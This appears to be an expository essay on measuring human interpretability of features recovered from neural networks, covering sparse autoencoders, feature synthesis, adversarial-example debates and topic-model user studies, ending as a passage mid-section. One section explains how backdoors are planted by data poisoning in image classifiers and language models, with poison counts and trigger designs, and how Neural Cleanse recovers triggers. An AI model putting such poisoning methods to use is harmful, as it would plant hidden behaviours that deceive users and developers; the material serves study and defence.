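# Whether people can understand the features recovered from neural networks, measured separately from accuracy

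## Features, triggers and the ways of recovering them

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the function fits a set of examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples but not what the network ends up computing, and reading the weights directly tells them very little about it. Interpretability research tries to find out what the trained network computes, often by extracting features from it. A feature is a property of inputs that the network detects and uses. A recovered feature is a feature presented to an analyst as a synthetic picture, a list of example texts or a small patch of pixels. Its human interpretability is how well people who look at it can do a task that requires understanding it, such as naming it or predicting where it will appear. Researchers can separately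 measure whether the recovered feature predicts or controls the network's output, without showing it to anyone.

### From input to output

The simplest case is a network that sorts images into classes. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write such a classifier as a function that takes an image, flattened into a list of numbers, and returns one probability for each class. The label is the class with the highest probability. Between the two ends lie layers, and layer $i$ computes

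$$a_i = \phi(w_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer (for the first layer, the image itself), $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $a_i$ is the activation of one neuron. Training searches for the weights that minimise a loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels, summed over the training examples.

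A language model has the same basic structure but different inputs and outputs. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the inside of a transformer as a running sum. Each position in the text has a vector, and each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron transforms each position separately. The activations are the entries of these vectors.

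Anyone who holds the weights can therefore read every activation exactly, for any input. What is missing is their meaning.

### What a feature is

Some neurons are easy to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire for curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron preferring a different orientation. A feature can be a single neuron like these or a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. The strength of such a direction on a given input is how far the activations extend along it.

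The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three candidates. The first counts any function of the input, including an arbitrary mixture like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on but no chemist has yet recognised. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour connected with it. They count any reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. Elsewhere, the same survey reserves "feature" for human-interpretable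 concepts, which is hard to reconcile with this definition. The wider definition is the useful one here because if features were understandable by definition, nobody could measure how often people understand them.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle common element, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny bonnets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates polysemanticity in language models with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

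The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, in directions at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

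Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.3 on each of its neighbours. This false signal is called interference. A ReLU with a small negative offset can filter it out if few features are active at once, so sharing works only when features are sparse (rarely active).

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large models. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic. If a layer stores two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. In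 either case, an analyst who inspects neurons one by one is looking along axes that do not match the features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that tries to find better axes. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an activation vector $x$ goes through two steps:

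$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

The rows of $M$ are the dictionary directions, the entries of $c$ state how much of each direction to use, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempted reconstruction. In the small language model Pythia-70M, $x$ has 512 entries, so a dictionary twice that width holds 1,024 directions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|c\|_1$$

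The squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ is the reconstruction error, which penalizes a dictionary that loses information about $x$. The sparsity penalty $\|c\|_1$ adds up the entries of $c$, which discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Counting the active entries would be a more direct penalty, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. The autoencoder could lower the sum without using fewer directions by shrinking every entry of $c$ and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also reduces the activation of features that are plainly present, a flaw that several newer variants try to repair.

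Cunningham and colleagues recovered a direction that fires almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the activations, the prediction of the token "s" fell most, as one would expect for possessives and for words like "let's". An analyst might label the direction "apostrophes", which is easy to understand but somewhat too broad, because the direction does not fire on every apostrophe. Other directions in the same dictionary cover those in "we'll" and "don't".

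The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts. Researchers hope that people will be able to recognise those parts, but the loss does not measure whether they can.

### Planting a trojan

The features described so far come from ordinary training, whereas a trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a network. The trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. Many papers call a trojan a "backdoor".

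The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means inserting doctored examples into the training set. For an image classifier, the attacker picks a trigger and a target label, adds the trigger to some of the training images, changes their labels to the target, then trains as usual. The network learns to associate the trigger with the target label because it must respond to the trigger to fit the doctored images. This response adds almost no loss on ordinary images, which do not contain the trigger. In the best-known demonstration, Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US street signs, using a yellow Post-it note as one of the triggers. The classifier labeled a stop sign with the trigger attached as a speed limit sign, while its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point.

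*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) formally states the two aims of a backdoor attack. The trigger must work on inputs the attacker chooses, and the network must perform about as well on clean inputs as it would have without the poisoning. The measure of the first aim is attack success rate, the share of inputs whose output changes to the target when someone adds the trigger. The measure of the second is accuracy on clean inputs, the share of unmodified inputs that the network labels correctly. The natural comparison is with a clean model, one trained in the same way without poisoned data.

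In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on four tasks, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. They poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data.

| Task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, trojaned network | Clean accuracy, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
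| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |

A customer who checks only the accuracy of a delivered network would have little reason to reject any of these, except perhaps the last.

Triggers in text work similarly. Early attacks on language models used rare strings such as "cf", according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues built each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Models trained on a corpus with 250 such documents wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million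 to 13 billion parameters, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Gibberish has no target label, so Souly and colleagues scored it by how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. For another trojan, which switched the model from English to German, they measured how often the model switched with the trigger present and how often it stayed in English without it. They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. This test is useful because a high attack success rate on the exact phrase doesn't show how much else would set off the same behaviour.

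### Three ways to recover a feature

The most direct method is to show the analyst the inputs that activate a feature most. To find them, a researcher runs a large dataset through the network and records how strongly each item activates a neuron or a dictionary direction. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) treats this as one of the two standard ways to read a sparse autoencoder; the other is to turn the feature up or down and watch the output. Real examples are easy to look at, and the analyst can also sample inputs that activate the feature only moderately to get some idea of its range.

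Relying on a dataset has two weaknesses. The top examples may share more than one property. If they all show dogs on lawns, either the dogs or the lawns could be responsible. The search also cannot return anything missing from the dataset. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about trojans, since an attacker has no reason to leave examples of the trigger in the data that the analyst receives.

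Feature synthesis generates new inputs that strongly activate a feature or an output, without using the dataset. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the basic method for images. The method starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the chosen neuron's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it.

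Optimising an image without constraints produces high-frequency noise to which the network responds strongly but in which a person sees nothing. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that fragile patterns disappear, or restrict the search to images that a separate generator network can produce. Stronger constraints yield more natural images, but with a strong generator it is hard to tell which parts of the image came from the network under study. Even a clean picture can mislead. For one neuron, a single synthesised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Several images optimised to differ from one another suggested fur texture instead, and the dataset examples, which included a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported this.

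Trigger inversion searches by optimisation for a small input pattern that forces a chosen output. *Neural Cleanse* is the standard version for image classifiers. It describes a candidate trigger by two objects. The pattern $\Delta$ is a full-size image of colours, and the mask $m$ assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original. Stamping the trigger onto an image $x$ then gives

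$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it completely. For a target label $y_t$, a set $X$ of clean images and a network $f$, the method solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

The term $\ell$ is a classification loss, which is small when the network gives the stamped images a high probability of being $y_t$, whatever they showed before. Minimising it therefore yields a pattern that works across images. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values and keeps the pattern small. Without it, the search could return a picture of the target class that covers each image completely, which would succeed every time but reveal nothing about the trigger. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ between the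 two terms during the search so that the pattern changes the classification of more than 99% of the clean images to the target class.

The analyst does not know which label an attacker chose, or whether there was an attacker, so the method repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the resulting masks. A planted trigger acts as a shortcut to its target label, so the mask for that label should be unusually small. Wang and colleagues use a standard outlier test to flag labels whose masks are far enough below the median size. The test flagged all six trojaned networks they examined and none of the matching clean models. However, it relies on the assumption that a small, effective pattern was planted, and some natural backdoors, patterns that work like triggers although nobody planted them, are also small and effective.

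The reversed triggers performed slightly better than the originals. Each had an attack success rate above 97.5%, compared with at least 97.0% for the attackers' triggers. In the four networks with the white square, the recovered pattern appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the square, with some pixels missing or off-colour. In the other two, which carried a different kind of trojan, it appeared elsewhere in the image and did not look like the planted trigger. All six searches succeeded by the measure the optimiser was given, but this leaves open whether the analyst now knows what the network responds to.

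## Why being understandable and being accurate are different properties

A computer can check whether a recovered trigger works or whether a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well. But whether an analyst learns anything from the result depends partly on the analyst, so human interpretability needs its own definition and test.

### Defining human interpretability by a task

Researchers use "interpretability" to mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three kinds of transparency from post-hoc explanations, which are added after training. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches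 a single solution. A post-hoc explanation, such as a picture of what a neuron responds to, may be useful without meeting any of these conditions.

Lipton used these distinctions to argue against the common belief that simple models are inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs is too large for anyone to simulate, and even a single weight can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

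Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to present something in terms a person can understand. This leaves "understand" undefined, so they turn to measurement and distinguish three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task with the system's help, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essential part of the real one, which is cheaper and does not require experts. A functionally-grounded evaluation scores a formal property, such as the model's sparsity, as a proxy for interpretability, without involving people.

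Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy for interpretability most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. For example, the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder is a good measure of interpretability only if people understand sparser dictionaries better.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" suggests three tasks for human-grounded evaluation. People can choose the better of two explanations, predict the output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out what change to the input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). The network does not have to be right for a participant to score well. For example, a participant who correctly predicts that a trojaned classifier will label a stop sign as a speed limit sign gets full credit.

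The human interpretability of a recovered feature is measured by how well people do a task. It is a matter of degree and depends on the audience, the format and the task as well as the feature. A set of example images may convey something that a synthesised picture does not, and a chemist may recognise a structure that means nothing to a layperson.

A person can perform well on a task without fully understanding the explanation they were given. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict a simulated AI that classified data series by the peaks and troughs in one region. The paper points out that someone could do well by learning which shape under the highlighted region goes with which class, without grasping the rule. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that a user who predicts a model correctly may still have misread the explanation, for example by treating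 an explanation of one decision as a general rule. Testing people on inputs unlike the examples they learned from should help, because shortcuts are more likely to fail on those inputs.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and the feeling of understanding

An explanation is plausible if it fits the evidence a person sees, and faithful if it describes what drives the network's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For the neuron that seemed to detect the top of a dog's head, the label "dog's head" was plausible but not faithful, because the neuron responded to fur texture.

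Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two properties and that the confusion is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that had no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot check faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Approval from human readers is therefore evidence of plausibility only. (The terms vary: they note that some authors use "human-interpretability" for mere readability.)

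An unfaithful explanation can still improve people's decisions, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they learn nothing about why an answer is right, because the highlights never influence the answers. A test of a recovered feature avoids this problem only if its score depends on the feature's own behaviour, for instance on whether people can pick out new inputs that activate it.

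A faithful explanation is not necessarily usable. The full list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful account of the network, but no one can understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports an experiment in which more correct explanations did not necessarily make participants better at predicting a simulated AI. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants reached high accuracy.

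The two properties can still rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared plausibility with a measure of faithfulness based on activation patching, a technique that swaps internal activations between runs to see what they affect. It found a positive correlation across a set of language models. The sample was small and a language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility, so this is weak evidence about human readers, but it is a reason not to treat plausibility as a sign of unfaithfulness.

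A person's feeling of having understood is a separate property. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) calls it subjective understanding, as opposed to objective understanding, which a test can reveal. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured both in an experiment that collected more than 2,100 responses from 32 trained undergraduates. The students first saw 16 inputs with a model's predictions but no explanations, and then predicted the model's outputs on further inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and repeated the predictions. In a counterfactual version, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input.

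Most of the five explanation methods produced no clear improvement. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour near one input, raised accuracy from an average of 71% by about 11 points on a table of personal records, but by only one point on film reviews. Explanations that compared the input with a similar known case added 9 to 10 points in the counterfactual test. The margins of error were mostly between 8 and 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed modest gains.

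The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test. A combination of several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

In one experiment covered by *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, people's confidence in their understanding consistently fell when they were asked to apply it. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In another experiment in the survey, showing people the inner workings of a model improved their objective understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it. According to *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), comparative research has found that perceived explainability correlates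 strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy on a task. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, but an analyst who feels more certain after reading a fluent description of a feature may be no better at predicting the feature's behavior.

### What "accuracy" can refer to

"Accuracy" is almost as ambiguous as "interpretability". Work on recovered features involves at least four kinds:

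| Kind of accuracy | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | How often the network's output is correct | The clean digit classifier labels 98.88% of test images correctly |
| Predictive power of a feature | How strongly the feature goes with the correct label | Pointed ears go with the label "cat" |
| Attack success rate | How often a trigger changes the output to the target | The white square works on 99.90% of digit images |
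| Fidelity of a reconstruction | How closely a substitute matches the original | The squared distance between an activation vector and the autoencoder's version of it |

A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another. The trojaned digit classifier had good task accuracy but also a working trigger. An autoencoder can have a small average reconstruction error and still miss a rarely active feature, because missing it adds little to the average.

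Jacovi and Goldberg discuss another form of fidelity, for explanations that are themselves models, such as lists of rules. This fidelity is the share of the original model's predictions that the explanation reproduces. Treating it as a measure of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning process. That assumption is doubtful, because a table of stored answers can match a calculator on every sum in the table without doing any arithmetic.

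Accuracy scores do not depend on whether a person understands the model, which is one reason to want an explanation as well. Lipton cites a model for predicting pneumonia deaths that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. The feature was easy to understand and predicted the data well, and a doctor who saw it could recognise a danger that the accuracy score did not reflect.

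The white square from the attacks on image classifiers shows that a pattern can be predictive in one network and not in another while staying equally easy to understand. Anyone can describe the square, and in the trojaned networks it is highly predictive because it nearly always forces the target label. It isn't predictive in a clean model, because nothing in the training data ties it to a label.

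Some patterns are neither easy to understand nor very predictive. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) decomposed small photographs of trucks and frogs into patterns. The high-frequency patterns, which vary rapidly across the picture, were less useful for telling trucks from frogs, and a person would find it hard to name any of them.

The remaining combination is a pattern that predicts well but means nothing to people. This case is the most troublesome for analysts, and research on adversarial examples provides its best-known demonstration.

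### A network that learned from seemingly wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Many researchers had regarded such errors as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations often change features that people do not perceive but that are useful for classifying ordinary images.

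Their definitions use the simplest case, in which each input $x$ has a label $y$ of either $+1$ or $-1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. (This is wider than a property that some network detects.) For a positive number $\rho$, the feature is $\rho$-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

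The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so the condition means that the feature is correlated with the correct answer. For a positive number $\gamma$, a useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations, usually all those below a certain size, and the infimum gives the worst case among them. A useful but non-robust feature clearly correlates with the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who can make small changes to those inputs can make it point, on average, away from the correct label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor features for being robust.

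To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier $C$ on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image they chose a new label $t$, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. They altered the image slightly to make $C$ assign it the new label. In symbols, they looked for the image $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that minimises the loss $L_C(x', t)$.
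4. They stored the altered image under the new label. To a person it still looks like the original image with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network on these altered images only.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with correct labels.

The new network never saw a label that a person would consider correct, yet it classified many ordinary images correctly:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
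|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The result with the fixed rule is more informative, although its accuracy is lower. Suppose the rule labels every cat "dog". A network that learned from the visible content would call cats dogs, and so would fail on ordinary photographs of cats. To get them right, a network has to learn from the small alterations, and these must resemble patterns in ordinary photographs of the right class.

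In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They built new training images that preserved only the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial examples. A second network, trained on these images in the ordinary way, was accurate on normal images and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. So ordinary classifiers are fragile at least partly because of what their training images contain.

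Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features. They also object to methods that force an explanation to look natural, because the constraints hide patterns that the network uses. This objection applies to the penalties used in feature synthesis, which may remove part of what excites a neuron.

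However, they describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible without testing whether people could understand them. Their evidence is that the altered images look almost the same as the originals. But a brittle feature can still be easy to describe. Adding a faint blue tint to a whole photograph requires only a small change to each pixel, and anyone can understand "slightly bluer". The experiment shows that networks can use patterns that people overlook in ordinary pictures. It does not test whether people could learn to recognise some of those patterns if they were displayed better.

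### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commentators, both sceptical at first, reproduced the experiment with mislabelled images. The disagreement was about what the results meant.

One worry was leakage, meaning that an alteration that pushes a picture towards "dog" might add faint traces of features that people recognise in dogs, and the new network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten features from a simple linear classifier, chosen because their robustness can be proved mathematically. A classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%,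 but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for the reduced ImageNet. With the fixed rule, accuracy was 6.81%, worse than guessing. So recognisable features explain part of the result with random labels, but Goh found no sign that they explain the result with the fixed rule.

In the other comment, on fragile features in linear models, Goh pointed out that mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust, though its usefulness comes entirely from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this problem with the definition but argued that it did not apply to their experiment. With such a mixture, the alteration would flip only the useless part, so the new network would link the robust part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images.

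Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a different explanation. The wrong labels come from a trained classifier, so they carry information about it, and a new network can recover some of that information. To show this, Wallace trained a classifier briefly, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, unaltered and labelled with its mistakes. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace also had a classifier of handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels reached 91% on real digits.

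In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team that they had this kind of transfer in mind. The new network recovers features of the first classifier, and it could do well on ordinary images only if those features were useful there. The effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures, which rules out a direct copy of the weights. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn from labels that look senseless even when the images have not been adversarially altered.

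Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are unrelated to useful features. The standard method changes an image in whatever direction makes the target label more probable. Nakkiran also required ten other networks trained for the same task to keep classifying the image correctly, which favours changes that exploit one network's peculiarities. The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, with one limit on the change to each pixel and another on the total change to the image.

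| Limit on the alteration | Method | Success on the attacked network | Success on a freshly trained network | Accuracy of a network trained on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Each pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Whole image | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Whole image | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The last column gives accuracy on ordinary images with correct labels. With Nakkiran's alterations, accuracy falls below chance because the new network learns the visible content instead of the alterations, and so predicts the shifted labels on more than 70% of ordinary images. An alteration can therefore control one network almost perfectly while carrying no useful information about the world. The same caution applies to trigger inversion, because its attack success rate also measures control over one network.

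Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which useful non-robust features should not exist. Each image was all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from $-1$ for black to $+1$ for white, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A large network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training early.

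Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They agreed that some arise from faults in the network, but said that repairing those faults would not remove the examples that depend on real patterns in the data. They also argued that Nakkiran's results count against Wallace's explanation. The labels in Nakkiran's training set agree with the first classifier just as well as those in the original experiment, but the new network did not recover that classifier's ability.

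After this exchange, there is good evidence that predictive patterns people overlook exist, but their origin is less clear. Some may be artefacts of how networks process images, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition instead. The accuracy figures also do not measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues strengthened the patterns in every training image and made the visible content misleading, so 43.7% is the accuracy a network can achieve by using them under artificial conditions.

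### Better predictions, less readable topics

Ten years earlier, researchers had used human participants to compare accuracy and readability directly in a much simpler kind of model, the topic model. A topic model summarises a collection of documents as a set of topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and each document is a mixture of topics. A topic about painting might give high probability to "artist", "gallery" and "museum". Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the words of documents left out of its training. They tended to assume that the topics were meaningful, often after looking at a few good examples.

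Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this assumption with two tasks. In word intrusion, participants see six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth is an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If the five topic words have nothing in common, people can only guess. The score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of participants who find the intruder:

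$$\mathrm{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_s = \omega)$$

Here $S$ is the number of participants, $i_s$ is the word that participant $s$ picked, and $\omega$ is the true intruder. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one when $i_s = \omega$ and zero otherwise.

Topic intrusion tests whether the model assigns sensible topics to documents. Participants read the title and first few sentences of a document and see four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics that the model considers most important for the document, and one is a randomly chosen topic with low probability. Participants choose the topic that does not belong. The score compares the weights that the model gives to the true intruder and to the participant's choice:

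$$\mathrm{TLO} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\log \theta_{\text{true}} - \log \theta_{s}\big)$$

The weight $\theta_{\text{true}}$ belongs to the true intruder and $\theta_s$ to the topic that participant $s$ picked. The best possible score is zero, and the score becomes more negative when people reject topics to which the model gives high weight. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify the intrusion test as a form of forward simulation, because participants have to distinguish the model's real output from a corrupted version.

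Chang and colleagues fitted three types of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight paid online workers completed each task. Chang and colleagues do not give the total number of judgments, but if they tested every topic once, the word intrusion task alone required 14,400.

The correlated topic model (CTM), which allows topics to occur together in documents more often than chance, usually did best on prediction. It had the best held-out likelihood in three of the six combinations of collection and number of topics, and in five of the six it ranked the words that actually appeared higher than the other models did. In most cases, however, its topics did worst with the human participants. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a simpler model that treats topics as nearly independent, usually did best at word intrusion.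 Across all the fitted models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower model precision.

A grouping of words can be statistically reasonable but hard for people to understand. In one *New York Times* topic, the most probable words included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. The model grouped these words because they tend to appear in the same articles, which helps it predict text, but people could not see why they belonged together.

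Part of the CTM's poor result may come from the test. Chang and colleagues point out that the CTM's topics are correlated, so an intruder could come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot even when the original topic makes sense. The trend was also weaker in topic intrusion, where the scores of LDA and the third model, pLSI, barely changed with the number of topics and the negative relation came mainly from the CTM. Still, the comparison shows that a model can improve its predictions without making its parts easier to understand, and it includes the human data that Ilyas and colleagues lacked.

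These results don't establish how often this happens in the features that analysts recover from neural networks. Chang and colleagues studied 18 fitted topic models, which are far simpler than neural networks, and Ilyas and colleagues designed their training sets to isolate patterns that people miss. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to sample recovered features from ordinary networks without selecting them for readability or strangeness, and test people on each one.

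## Testing understanding with human participants

Researchers have measured how often people understand recovered features by adapting forward simulation, a test in which people predict a model's output. In the adapted test, participants study a recovered feature and then predict how strongly new images activate it. Researchers compare these predictions with the network's actual activations.

### Choosing between two images

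In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on the intermediate layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position in the image. The outputs of one detector form a grid called a feature map, and the researchers used the average over this grid as the feature's activation.

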